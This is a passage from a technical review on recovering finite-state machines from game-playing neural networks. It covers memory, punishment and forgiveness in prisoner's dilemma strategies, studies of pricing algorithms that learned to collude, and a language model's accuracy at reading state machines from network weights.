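Merging a and b discards the fact that the game has just begun. Merging c and d discards the network's separate record of repeated defection. The original machine is in c after the history CD and in d after DD, so it stores whether the partner also defected in the round before last. But it responds to every continuation in the same way from both codes, so by the definition it doesn't remember that earlier defection. The record is also lost once the partner cooperates, since cooperation leads to b from either code.

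The merged machine predicts the moves in the table just as well. It is also the right form for checking whether two machines play the same strategy, so Crayton compares recovered machines with the target's minimal form, ignoring how the states are numbered. But minimization discards evidence about what the network keeps in its memory.

Sometimes the lost record does affect play, but the table does not show this because it contains only the most probable move for each code. Suppose the network defects with probability 0.80 in code c and 0.99 in code d. It then cooperates 20% of the time after a first defection, but only 1% of the time after repeated ones. The partner would notice the difference over many games, but the minimal machine would show plain tit-for-tat. It is therefore worth comparing the move probabilities of two codes before merging them.

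A record of defection that doesn't affect play now may affect it after further training. If the network already has a separate hidden state for repeated defection, training it to respond might only require changing how hidden states map to moves. A network without that state would first have to learn to record repeated defection.

### Reading the machine before minimization

Danesh and colleagues argue that researchers who want to understand a policy should start with the unminimized machine, because merging can join states that differ in meaning. For example, they show four screen images from clearly different moments in Pong that all lead into the same state of the minimal machine.

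The analysis focuses on decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. Four simplifications of the diagram make these points visible in a machine with hundreds or thousands of states.

- They replace a run of states without any branching by a single arrow, marked with the number of steps.
- They unroll loops that play goes round only once per visit, because these look like decisions but aren't.
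- They combine parallel arrows that connect the same two states.
- They collapse the periods at the beginning and end of a game when the player's actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods are.

None of these changes affects the machine's behaviour. In Bowling, they showed that only 5 of the machine's 630 states were decision points.

Minimization can create decision points that the original machine lacked. For the game Boxing, one unminimized machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so it played a fixed sequence of actions. The minimal version had 19 states, all of them decision points. Someone who saw only the minimal machine would think the policy responded to the screen at every step.

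Missing entries in the transition table probably explain this, and the same thing could happen in the prisoner's dilemma. A network could, for example, ignore its partner and repeat C, C, D, using one code for each of the three moves. If all the recorded games are against a partner who opens with D and then copies the network's last move, the partner repeats D, C, C. Each code then occurs with only one partner move, so there are no decision points.

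One cooperating code occurs only with D and the other only with C, so the two never have entries in the same column. An algorithm for incomplete tables can therefore merge them into one state, which leads to cooperation again if the partner defects and to defection if the partner cooperates. The resulting two-state machine reproduces every recorded game, but it appears to retaliate against cooperation, even though the network's moves don't depend on the partner's. Running the network on both partner moves from every code fills in the missing entries and prevents the merger.

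The simplified diagrams are most useful for strategies with long fixed responses. Soft Grudger, another strategy in the Axelrod library, responds to a defection with four defections and two cooperative moves, and ignores the partner until the last of these. Its smallest Moore machine has six states, but only the ordinary cooperating state is a decision point. The simplified diagram would have just that state and one long arrow that leaves it after a defection and returns to it. The arrow also makes it easy to see that the strategy does not record further defections during the five rounds in which it ignores the partner. For the four-code version of tit-for-tat, the simplifications would change nothing, because all four codes are decision points.

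### Pruning a branch on defection

A decision point shows that the machine's next state depends on the observation, but not that this dependence helps the player. Danesh and colleagues use functional pruning to test whether it helps, removing branches and measuring the effect on the score.

1. At each decision point, rank the branches by how often play takes them.
2. Remove the least frequent branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down the most frequent branch instead.
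3. Run the modified machine. If its score has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat with the next branch.

After the simplifications, one machine for Pong had a single decision point. Once per round, it entered one of three loops, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing all but one of the loops left the score at its maximum of 21, so the decision had no strategic value.

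Pruning had the largest effect in Space Invaders, where it cut the decision points in one machine from 102 to none and left the score unchanged at 1,820. The machines for all seven Atari games had no decision points after pruning, so a fixed sequence of actions did as well as the original policy in each game.

A fixed sequence could succeed only because these versions of the games were deterministic. On Lunar Lander, which is random, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in another. When Danesh and colleagues tried random versions of the Atari games, different episodes passed through largely different states, and the machines were hard to analyse.

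In the prisoner's dilemma, the pruning test for a branch on defection checks whether the player would earn less if the machine treated a defection in that state as a cooperation. If the machine is tit-for-tat, removing the defection branch from state 0 prevents it from ever entering state 1, so it always cooperates. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns 3 points per round with or without the branch, so the test would remove the branch. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 1 point per round after the first round, while the pruned machine earns 0, so the test would keep the branch.

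The result therefore depends on the choice of partners and the tolerance. If nine partners in ten play tit-for-tat and one always defects, pruning lowers the long-run average payoff from 2.8 to 2.7, a loss of 3.6%. Danesh and colleagues accepted losses of 4.5% in one Lunar Lander machine and 4.7% in one Acrobot machine. At a tolerance that large, the test would delete the machine's only response to defection.

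A player gains nothing by watching a partner whose moves depend only on the player's last n moves, because the partner's own past moves don't affect what the partner does next. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that the player then has a best response that also depends only on the player's own last n moves. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point for tit-for-tat, where a best response requires only the player's own last move. Against tit-for-two-tats, with no discounting, a best response is to alternate between D and C. The partner never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates, and the player averages 4 points per round without observing the partner's moves.

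This theorem means that a pruning test against one fixed partner may show no benefit from a response to defection that would be valuable in a mixed population. It doesn't imply that every defection branch in a given machine is removable, because pruning changes one transition and leaves the rest of the strategy as it was. In a mixed population, the player doesn't know what kind of partner it has met, so the partner's moves are informative. Crayton's policy-writing task draws the partner from a population of strategies and includes only games in which the best policy clearly outscores always making the same move. A pruning test needs a similar variety of partners, including some that exploit unconditional cooperation, and should report the payoff against each type as well as the average.

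Even with well-chosen partners, pruning measures whether responding to a defection improves the machine's score, not whether the machine remembers the defection. If a grim-trigger machine plays only against partners who never defect first, deleting its defection branch doesn't lower its score, even though the original machine would respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

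## Punishment and forgiveness as properties of states

A machine whose state records a partner's defection may defect once, defect until the partner cooperates again, or never cooperate again. The transition table shows which of these it does, so punishment and forgiveness can be defined in terms that anyone can check against it.

A punishment state is a defecting state that the machine enters from a cooperating state because the partner defected. As in the definition of memory, "because" involves a comparison: if the partner had cooperated in that round, the machine would have gone to a cooperating state. This rules out a machine that alternates between C and D whatever the partner does, since any defection that follows the partner's would have happened anyway.

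Forgiveness is a path of transitions from a punishment state back to a cooperating state. Any other defecting states on the path belong to the same punishment.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, distinguish forgiveness from leniency, which means being slow to punish in the first place. State 1 of tit-for-two-tats is lenient in this sense, because the machine still cooperates there after a defection. In their experiment, 384 people played the repeated game, in most treatments with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a move. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, errors made players much more lenient but only somewhat more forgiving. With errors, players cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. They returned to cooperation after a breakdown in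 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28%.

### What opens the way back

Tit-for-tat, Pavlov and grim trigger all stay in their cooperating state while the partner cooperates and move to their defecting state when the partner defects. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this the conditional cooperation element. Two-state machines that share this element differ only in their two transitions from the defecting state, so there are four such machines.

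| Strategy | From the defecting state, if partner plays C | If partner plays D | What opens the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Keeps defecting | The partner's cooperation |
| Pavlov | Keeps defecting | Cooperates | The partner's continued defection |
| Forgiver | Cooperates | Cooperates | Elapsed time |
| Grim trigger | Keeps defecting | Keeps defecting | Nothing |

Forgiver defects once after its partner defects, then cooperates again whatever the partner did in the meantime. Tit-for-two-tats has one more state than tit-for-tat, but both stop punishing when the partner cooperates.

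A machine can have a path back to cooperation that is never followed in play. A Pavlov machine in its defecting state keeps defecting for as long as its partner cooperates, so a partner who only cooperates cannot restore mutual cooperation.

A punishment that ends with time can also last longer than one round. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes an agent that punishes this way in video games where cooperation is a long sequence of actions. The agent estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, it defects for k turns and then returns to cooperation, with k large enough that the partner loses more than it gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual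 defection, so k = 1 only cancels the gain and k = 2 is the shortest effective punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich compare the agent to Pavlov, because neither needs the partner to cooperate during the punishment before it cooperates again. But Pavlov needs the partner to defect, so the agent is closer to a slower Forgiver.

### One mistaken defection

Suppose two copies of the same strategy are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The table shows what happens next if each machine observes only the other player's moves. The first letter in each pair is the move of the player who made the mistake.

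| Strategy | Round 1 (mistake) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Pavlov | DC | CD | DD | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |

When one of two players using the same strategy defects by mistake, tit-for-two-tats players keep cooperating, tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Pavlov players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. If the machines take both players' moves as input, the outcome is the same, but Pavlov and grim trigger skip the round in which only the other player defects, because the player who slipped defects again immediately.

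Despite their name, the two Forgivers in the last row take turns defecting, just as tit-for-tat players do. Each forgives after one round, but by then its retaliation has set off the other's. Forgiveness in each machine is therefore not enough for the pair to return to mutual cooperation.

With repeated mistakes, two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating only half the time, however rare the mistakes are. Let ε be the probability that a player makes the wrong move, and let p be the probability that one player cooperates in a given round. The other player copies that move in the next round, unless it makes a mistake, and so cooperates with probability

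p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from ½ by 1 − 2ε, and for any ε between 0 and ½ the distance shrinks to zero. A lower error rate only slows this down. The distance halves about every 7 rounds if ε is 5%, and about every 34 rounds if ε is 1%. In the long run all four outcomes are equally likely, so the players average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Generous tit-for-tat solves this problem by forgiving at random.

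### Forgiver in the alternating game

Zagorsky and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the players take turns, and Forgiver does recover there. After a mistaken defection, the partner defects once, the first player defects once in reply, and then both cooperate. Tit-for-tat does worse than in the simultaneous game, because after one mistake both players defect until another mistake happens. Pavlov also fails to recover.

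The comparison covered all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two states can play. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner b points, and each match has 100 rounds. In the main case, b is 3 and players make the wrong move 5% of the time. Two players who always cooperated without errors would earn 200 points each. With errors, two Forgivers earn 174.8 each, two Pavlov players 106.5 and two tit-for-tat players 104.5. The formula above also gives 104.5 for tit-for-tat when summed over the 200 moves of a match.

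To find out which strategies would spread, Zagorsky and colleagues simulated populations in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than average. They started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies.

| Benefit b | Ends in always defect | Ends in grim trigger | Ends in an alliance led by Forgiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

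(A similar alliance, led by a version of Forgiver that opens with a defection, accounts for the remaining few percent.)

At b = 3, Forgiver makes up 82.6% of the alliance and six other strategies make up the rest. A population of only Forgivers can be invaded, because against them tit-for-tat earns 178.1 and unconditional cooperation 177.2, both more than the 174.8 Forgivers earn against each other. A player who always defects earns only 148.4 against Forgivers and can't invade. In an infinitely long game, Forgiver resists such players if b/c, the ratio of benefit to cost, is greater than (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which is about 2.3 at a 5% error rate. But against a constant defector, Forgiver loses 36.1 points over the match, while tit-for-tat gains 5.1.

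The result depends on the restriction to deterministic machines. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* examines strategies that depend on the last round and may choose at random. When errors occur, every stable cooperative strategy in the alternating game cooperates with some intermediate probability after mutual defection, but none is evolutionarily stable. These strategies return to cooperation at random, as generous tit-for-tat does.

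### Sink states

A sink state is a state whose transitions all lead back to itself. Grim trigger's defecting state is one, and so is the only state of a machine that always cooperates. Pipes (2022), in *Understanding Sink State Formation in Finite State Machines Using the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained 18-state machines to find out when sink states appear.

Pipes trained one set of machines by evolution and another by reinforcement learning. Each evolving population had 50 machines, which played 50-round games and produced mutated copies, and the best-scoring half survived. For the reinforcement learners, the program gave each possible move and transition a weight based on the reward over the next two turns, then fixed the highest-weighted ones at the end of training. Most partners defected at random with a set probability, and Pipes trained 1,000 populations and 1,000 reinforcement learners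 for each probability.

Evolved machines had the most sink states when the partner defected about 65% of the time. When the partner defected between 35% and 85% of the time, the best machine in a population most often had exactly one. Reinforcement learners usually had none, except against a partner that always defected. Sink states were rare in both groups against tit-for-tat, and every trained machine earned 150 points in that match, with or without one.

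Always defecting is the best reply to a partner who defects at random, whatever the probability of defection, because the player's moves don't affect the partner's. A machine therefore doesn't need to respond to the partner at all, which casts doubt on Pipes's suggestion that sink states help against erratic partners by making the response consistent. The scores fit this reading. Evolved machines with sink states scored about 1 point more than those without, while reinforcement learners with sink states scored about 1.3 points less. These differences are around 1% of the roughly 120 points that always defecting earns against a partner who defects 65% of the time.

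The sink states are probably not pure chance, however, since a randomly wired 18-state machine has only 0.06 of them on average. Perhaps evolution favours a defecting sink because a machine that has reached one is safe from harmful mutations in its other states. In any case, the sink cannot be there to discourage defection by a partner who doesn't respond.

The two groups are also hard to compare because the reinforcement learners are Moore machines, which have one move per state, while the evolved machines are Mealy machines, which attach moves to transitions. A sink state in a Mealy machine can still answer C with C and D with D, as the sink that makes up the whole Mealy machine for tit-for-tat does. A researcher therefore needs to check which moves a machine makes in a sink before calling it unforgiving.

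### Other explanations for a defecting state

Even in a Moore machine, a state that meets the definition of punishment may be there for another reason.

Permanent defection may be a best response to a partner whom the player expects to keep defecting. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that always defecting did badly against the actual mix of players in their experiment, but was the best reply to a belief that most others would always defect. A network trained to be optimal against a known population could acquire grim trigger's table by learning that partners who defect once usually do so again.

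A defecting state may also be a probe for weakness. A probing player defects, keeps defecting if the partner still cooperates, and returns to cooperation if the partner retaliates. These are Pavlov's transitions from its defecting state, so Pavlov uses the same state to punish a partner who defected and to exploit one who never retaliates. In Zagorsky's payoffs, Pavlov earns 230.9 against an unconditional cooperator, who earns 67.3.

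Or it may be a leftover of training, like many of Pipes's sink states.

Conversely, some states help sustain cooperation without meeting the definition. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a four-state machine for the strategy TFT-ATFT. If a player using it defects by mistake, it deliberately defects once more and then cooperates while its partner retaliates. Two such players are cooperating again in the third round after the mistake. The player's second defection responds to its own error, not to anything the partner did. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found pricing algorithms whose strategies ignore the rival's actions and sustain high prices through "self-punishment".

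Three kinds of experiment could help to separate these explanations.

- Change the payoffs and train again. (The machine does not observe payoffs, so changing them without retraining does nothing.) If defecting states exist to protect future cooperation, they should lose that role when the discount factor is too low for future payoffs to matter. A leftover should show no such pattern.
- Change the training partners. A best response to constant defectors should disappear when there are none in the population, and a probe should disappear when nobody can be exploited. A leftover should come and go between training runs with little effect on the score.
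- Force one deviation. Let two trained players settle into cooperation, make one of them defect for a single round, then let both play on and record the moves and payoffs.

An extracted machine's transition table already gives its response to a forced defection. Running the experiment also shows what the other player does next and whether the defection raised the defector's payoff.

### Forced deviations in pricing algorithms

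The best-known use of the forced-deviation test is an economics study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two sellers who repeatedly choose one of 15 prices. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both do well if both charge high prices, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Each seller uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every price in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 situations. The sellers have no hidden state, and their memory is entirely in the input.

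The sellers learned to charge high prices. Calvano and colleagues then forced one of them to undercut the other for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within 5–7 periods. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the deviating seller 3–4% of its discounted profit. Grim trigger never appeared, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the random experimentation during training. Under grim trigger, an experiment by either seller would have trapped both in a long price war.

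Calvano and colleagues measured sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Sellers reached over 80% at the usual discount factor of 0.95 but only 16% at 0.35. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, profits on this scale fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered as the sellers kept learning.

They concluded that punishment sustained the high prices. One piece of evidence is that both sellers cut their prices further after a small forced cut. There is no obvious reason why a system that was simply drifting back to its resting point would do that.

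One line of criticism applies the same test to a smaller problem. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the number of prices to two, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma with 16 possible strategies per seller. Only three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. In their simulations, 41% of pairs ended up with both sellers playing Pavlov and 2.4% with both playing grim trigger. About 53% reached no equilibrium at all, yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time. (In a simplified market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learners play Pavlov.)

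den Boer and colleagues then constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-deviation test without being an equilibrium. The first seller defects only if it has just defected against a cooperator. The second defects only if it has just cooperated with a defector. If the first is forced to defect, the next round is mutual defection, and then both cooperate. This is how two Pavlov players would behave, and with den Boer's payoffs the deviation is unprofitable if the discount factor is above 0.27. But the first seller never punishes anyone, so the second could defect in every round without consequences. Forcing the second seller to deviate as well would have revealed this, which is a good reason to run the test on both players.

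Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a forced price rise also sets off a price war, even though the rise benefits the rival. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that this is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes price rises, though they called the price war puzzling. They reserve "spurious" for high prices that persist when punishment is impossible or pointless, which they found with a different exploration method. The prisoner's dilemma has no exact counterpart to the price-rise test, because defection is the only possible departure from mutual cooperation. The nearest equivalent is to force a cooperative move during a run of mutual defection.

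The most thorough criticism comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers, stopped the learning, and reproduced the original pattern in nearly all of them before looking for other explanations.

In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices. These sellers would return to their old prices after any disturbance, so we can infer little about the cause from the return itself. Even pairs with random value tables returned after a forced deviation 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. But always ending in the same place is still compatible with punishment, even though it isn't evidence for it. Two Pavlov players who observe both moves reach mutual cooperation from all four possible outcomes, and Pavlov has a punishment state.

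Their calculation of the best possible deviation is a stronger objection, because the price war did not deter it. The one-period price cut that researchers had tried was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that planned its whole sequence of prices against its partner's fixed strategy could raise its profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, the gain was still 10.4%.

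The sellers also cooperated poorly with opponents they had not trained with. When they were paired with unfamiliar sellers and learning was kept off, the price index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Against an opponent programmed to play grim trigger, 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a forgiving punishment strategy and a grim one in the same table format, and both worked as intended, so the format did not cause these failures. They explain that training rarely reaches situations far from the usual prices, so the table entries for those situations are close to arbitrary.

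*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), by contrast, reports the punishment pattern in every run that reached equilibrium play, with less variation than in the Q-learning results. About 20% of the runs where the tested deviation was profitable showed the same pattern, but too weakly to deter it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they punish as grim trigger does. The answer probably depends on the algorithm and the training, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether neural networks would learn more selective responses.

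### How much the label should claim

Purely structural labels are exact and need only the machine's table. Two researchers with the same machine will agree on which states are punishment states and which inputs lead out of each, without knowing how the network was trained, whom it played or why the state arose. The labels also apply to states that a particular set of partners never triggers, which a score-based test against those partners would miss.

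Some economists require more than a structural label before they call a state punishment, because in the theory of repeated games punishment makes defection unprofitable. A reader who sees the word will assume that it does, but a structural label doesn't establish that. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, Pavlov has a punishment state that doesn't deter any partner who discounts the future. A partner who defects twice in a row earns 5 and then 1, after which Pavlov cooperates again. Cooperating would have earned 3 and 3. The totals are equal, but defecting brings the larger payoff first, so it is better at every discount factor below 1. Against tit-for-tat, by contrast, steady cooperation is a best response once the discount factor reaches 2/3.

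The structural label is best used to describe what the machine does. Whether the punishment deters defection is a separate claim that requires a calculation, which is easy for a small extracted machine. Once the machine is fixed, the partner faces a planning problem with one situation per machine state, and a program can find the best plan exactly. If that plan is to cooperate throughout, the punishment deters defection at those payoffs and that discount factor. Forcing a one-round deviation tests only one of the partner's alternatives.

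## What has been recovered from networks that play the prisoner's dilemma

The definitions of memory, punishment and forgiveness apply to any finite-state machine, but researchers have recovered very few machines from recurrent networks that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In those cases, the network had learned to imitate or predict a strategy the researchers already knew. Other recurrent networks have learned the game from payoffs, but nearly all the evidence about them is about how they play.

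### Networks that learned to predict a partner

Taiji and Ikegami (1998), in *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, studied players that use a recurrent network to predict the partner's next move. The network's input is the player's own last move. Its output is a number between 0 (cooperation) and 1 (defection), which the program rounds to 0 or 1. After every round, the program retrains the network on the game so far, giving recent rounds the most weight. At the usual setting, a round 20 moves back has about an eighth of the weight of the latest one. To choose a move, the program uses the network to predict the score for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the player's next ten moves, then picks the sequence with the highest score.

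In the simplest version, the network carries only two numbers from round to round, so Taiji and Ikegami could plot its memory directly. They fed every sequence of eight moves into a trained network and plotted where its outputs ended up. If the network has learned a small finite-state machine, the points cluster in a few places that correspond to the machine's states.

Against tit-for-tat, the plot matched the strategy's two-state diagram, and the player cooperated for at least 100 rounds after a scripted opening. Against tit-for-two-tats, the plot also matched the strategy's diagram, and the network predicted every move. After three cooperative moves, the player began to alternate between defection and cooperation, which is the best reply. The scripted openings mixed cooperation with defection. Taiji and Ikegami note that the network could fail to learn tit-for-tat after an opening of pure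 cooperation or pure defection, which would expose it to only one of the partner's two responses.

Another partner responded to defection at random, following tit-for-tat with probability 1/3 and tit-for-two-tats with probability 2/3. With this partner, the points after a first defection spread out between a prediction of cooperation and a prediction of defection. A plot like this can show randomness that a table of most probable moves would not show.

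The player settled into steady cooperation with this partner, which Taiji and Ikegami describe as the best reply, but that seems wrong at the usual payoffs. A player who alternates between D and C gets 5 points for defecting and then an average of 2 for cooperating, because the partner retaliates a third of the time. This averages 3.5 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The network's predictions reflected the partner's unpredictability, but rounding them to C or D may have discarded the probabilities.

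When two of these players met, both started with an accurate model of tit-for-tat, learned from 20 scripted rounds. Within about ten rounds of free play, the models no longer had a clear structure. They occasionally became clear again for a while, but settled only after about 210 rounds, when both players always defected.

One reason is that each player retrained its network after every round, so neither had a fixed strategy for the other to learn. Taiji and Ikegami also found that very different weights could fit the same moves about equally well, so a little new data could switch a network from one model of its partner to another. Two networks could fit the same record of play and still predict different moves by the partner after some other history.

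These plots show that a recurrent network can hold tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats as a few separate states. However, the states belong to the partner's strategy. The player chooses its own response to a defection by searching over ten future moves, so the plot alone doesn't show whether the player punishes or forgives. Taiji and Ikegami compared the plots with the known diagrams but did not extract a transition table.

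### Reading machines from the weights

In Crayton's experiments the network chooses the moves itself, and the result is a complete transition table. A mid-size open language model, deepseek-v4.1-flash-1017, does the extraction. It receives a network's 1,218 weights as text and has to write down the state machine the network implements. It gets one reply and no tools, so it can't run the network and has to work out from the weights how the hidden units respond to each move.

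Crayton used eight target machines. Each had a network compiled by the fixed recipe and a disguised version of that network. Crayton also trained networks to imitate the targets, but training did not reproduce the two largest machines exactly, so there were only six trained networks. The language model made three attempts at each network.

A reply counted as correct if its machine made the same moves as the network on every sequence of up to ten partner moves. The model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies. In 61 of these, the machine was also isomorphic to the smallest form of the target, which means that the two are identical apart from the names of their states. (Only 55 replies had the right number of states, presumably because some contained duplicate states that disappear in minimization.)

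A second task used a different set of machines. The model had to list the network's moves after the empty history and after every sequence of one to three partner moves, 15 histories in all.

| How the network was made | Machine recovered | All 15 moves correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 22 of 24 | 21 of 21 |
| Disguised | 22 of 24 | 13 of 15 |
| Trained | 18 of 18 | Not tested |

In one of the four failures to recover the machine, the model produced a 36-state machine for a two-state target, and it went wrong after two rounds. The other three replies apparently reached the length limit before giving an answer. In the second task, both failures came from the same disguised network, and both times the model listed the right moves but shifted them by one position.

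The model listed all 15 moves correctly in 10 of 12 replies about randomly generated machines and in all six replies about networks with scrambled weights, so it was not simply recognizing textbook strategies. It also needed more than summary statistics of the weights, which in compiled networks indicate the number of states but do not distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat.

The perfect score on trained networks is encouraging because the networks were not trained to have readable weights. But the score comes from six networks, and Crayton kept a network only if it matched its target on every sequence up to a set depth. The test therefore excluded networks that had only roughly learned their strategies, and Koul's and Weiss's experiments suggest that such networks are hard to extract machines from.

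A researcher can recover the machine by running the network, without reading its weights. Crayton also tried a simple search that adjusts a candidate machine until it fits the network's observed behaviour. The search was given the correct number of states. It recovered one of the eight machines from 4 probes, five from 16, six from 64 and all eight from 256. Crayton presents these results as a minimum for comparison, because L* is a stronger method.

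The language model was much worse at changing a network than at reading one. To test this, Crayton took networks that played optimally and altered the move in one state. The model had to correct the weights and give the shortest sequence of partner moves that exposed the fault. It repaired the network in 4 of 18 replies and located the fault in 5, but did both in only 2.

Undoing the change requires altering two weights, but the model's median patch altered one. All four successful repairs altered a single weight, which happened to produce a different strategy with the same optimal payoff. Crayton suspected that the prompt had encouraged small patches by mentioning a change to "one output". With new wording, the median patch rose to two weights, but the model repaired only 2 of 18. The task also requires the model to know the best strategy against the described partners, so a failed repair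 doesn't prove that it misread the weights.

None of Crayton's networks learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, so the experiments do not test whether learning from payoffs produces a small discrete strategy. They show that a language model can recover such a strategy when the network contains one.

### Players that learned from payoffs

Crayton's policy-writing task, in which the partner comes from a mixed population, suggests that training networks for payoff may produce unfamiliar machines. Crayton calculated the optimum for each of 20 repeated games with two moves per player. In 17 of them, no familiar strategy reached the optimum, so a network that learned it would yield a machine without a standard name. In the median game, the best familiar strategy closed only about 40% of the gap between always making the same move and playing optimally.

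Many players that have learned the prisoner's dilemma from payoffs have no hidden memory to extract. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), a feed-forward network learned tit-for-tat by playing against a partner that searches for its own best reply. The network has only five inputs, the opening and the four outcomes of the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe its whole strategy. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) trained a small network that also sees only the previous moves. It went from always defecting to Pavlov in about 6,000 training iterations, and researchers could follow the change by plotting its probability of cooperating after each outcome.

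Harper and colleagues trained finite-state machines directly, so they had no need for extraction. They trained these machines with an evolutionary algorithm, although the paper's title includes the words "reinforcement learning". The algorithm keeps a population of 40 machines. In each of 500 generations, it retains the ten with the highest average payoff against a large collection of published strategies and makes altered versions of them.

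In Harper and colleagues' main tournament, the best 16-state machine averaged 2.95 points per round, although two of its states went unused. A four-state machine and a feed-forward network with five hidden units each scored 2.91, so the extra states added little. The published diagrams of two 16-state machines let readers look for punishment states. The researchers mostly discuss how the strategies play, and note that the top ones never defect first and are quick to retaliate.

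A table of most probable moves can leave out much of a player's behaviour, as another of their players shows. This player is a memory-one strategy trained by particle swarm optimization, a search method that moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. It cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD, where the player's own move is written first. It retaliates against about half of first defections, but a player that followed the table of its most probable moves would repeat its own last move, so after opening with C it would always cooperate.

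Recurrent networks have learned the iterated prisoner's dilemma from payoffs since at least the 1990s. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared Q-learners that stored their estimates in lookup tables with ones that used recurrent networks. All learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more difficulty against other learners, and those with lookup tables, longer history windows and longer exploration did best there.

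Sandholm and Crites summarize findings about the recurrent networks' performance, not about what the networks stored. Success against tit-for-tat reveals little about memory, because a patient player's best reply is steady cooperation, which a one-state machine can produce.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained policies that are closer to the ones extraction methods were designed for, since each is a GRU that can use the full history of the game. Their training method, POLA, builds on LOLA, in which a player accounts for how its current strategy will affect what the partner learns next. GRU policies trained with plain LOLA often learned to always defect, while those trained with POLA cooperated with each other almost all the time.

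Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained policies against a partner that always defects. The POLA policies defected with high probability, so they had not learned unconditional cooperation. However, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and tit-for-two-tats would all pass both tests. Pavlov would fail the second, because it cooperates every other round against a constant defector. Nobody reported how the networks respond to one defection followed by a return to cooperation, which would distinguish the other three strategies. The results are averages over ten training runs, which may have produced different strategies.

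In simpler experiments with one round of memory, Zhao and colleagues counted a pair of players as having found tit-for-tat if the pair earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and each player cooperated with probability below 0.65 after a defection. A player that forgave 60% of defections could therefore count as playing tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and also report the probabilities themselves.

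Those experiments also showed that two networks with the same strategy can respond differently to further training. Zhao and colleagues set up two networks with different weights but matching probabilities of cooperating in every situation. After one LOLA update, the two had very different strategies. Before the update, an extracted machine that describes only the moves would have been identical for both networks, so it could not have predicted the difference. POLA largely removes this effect by penalizing changes in the strategy instead of changes in the weights.

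### In-context inference about the partner

The most recent of these studies, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), trained networks to adapt to an unknown partner within a single game. The networks were GRUs with 128 hidden units, and each game lasted 100 rounds. Each network played half of its training games with another learning network and half with a partner that followed a memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. The network was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the moves.

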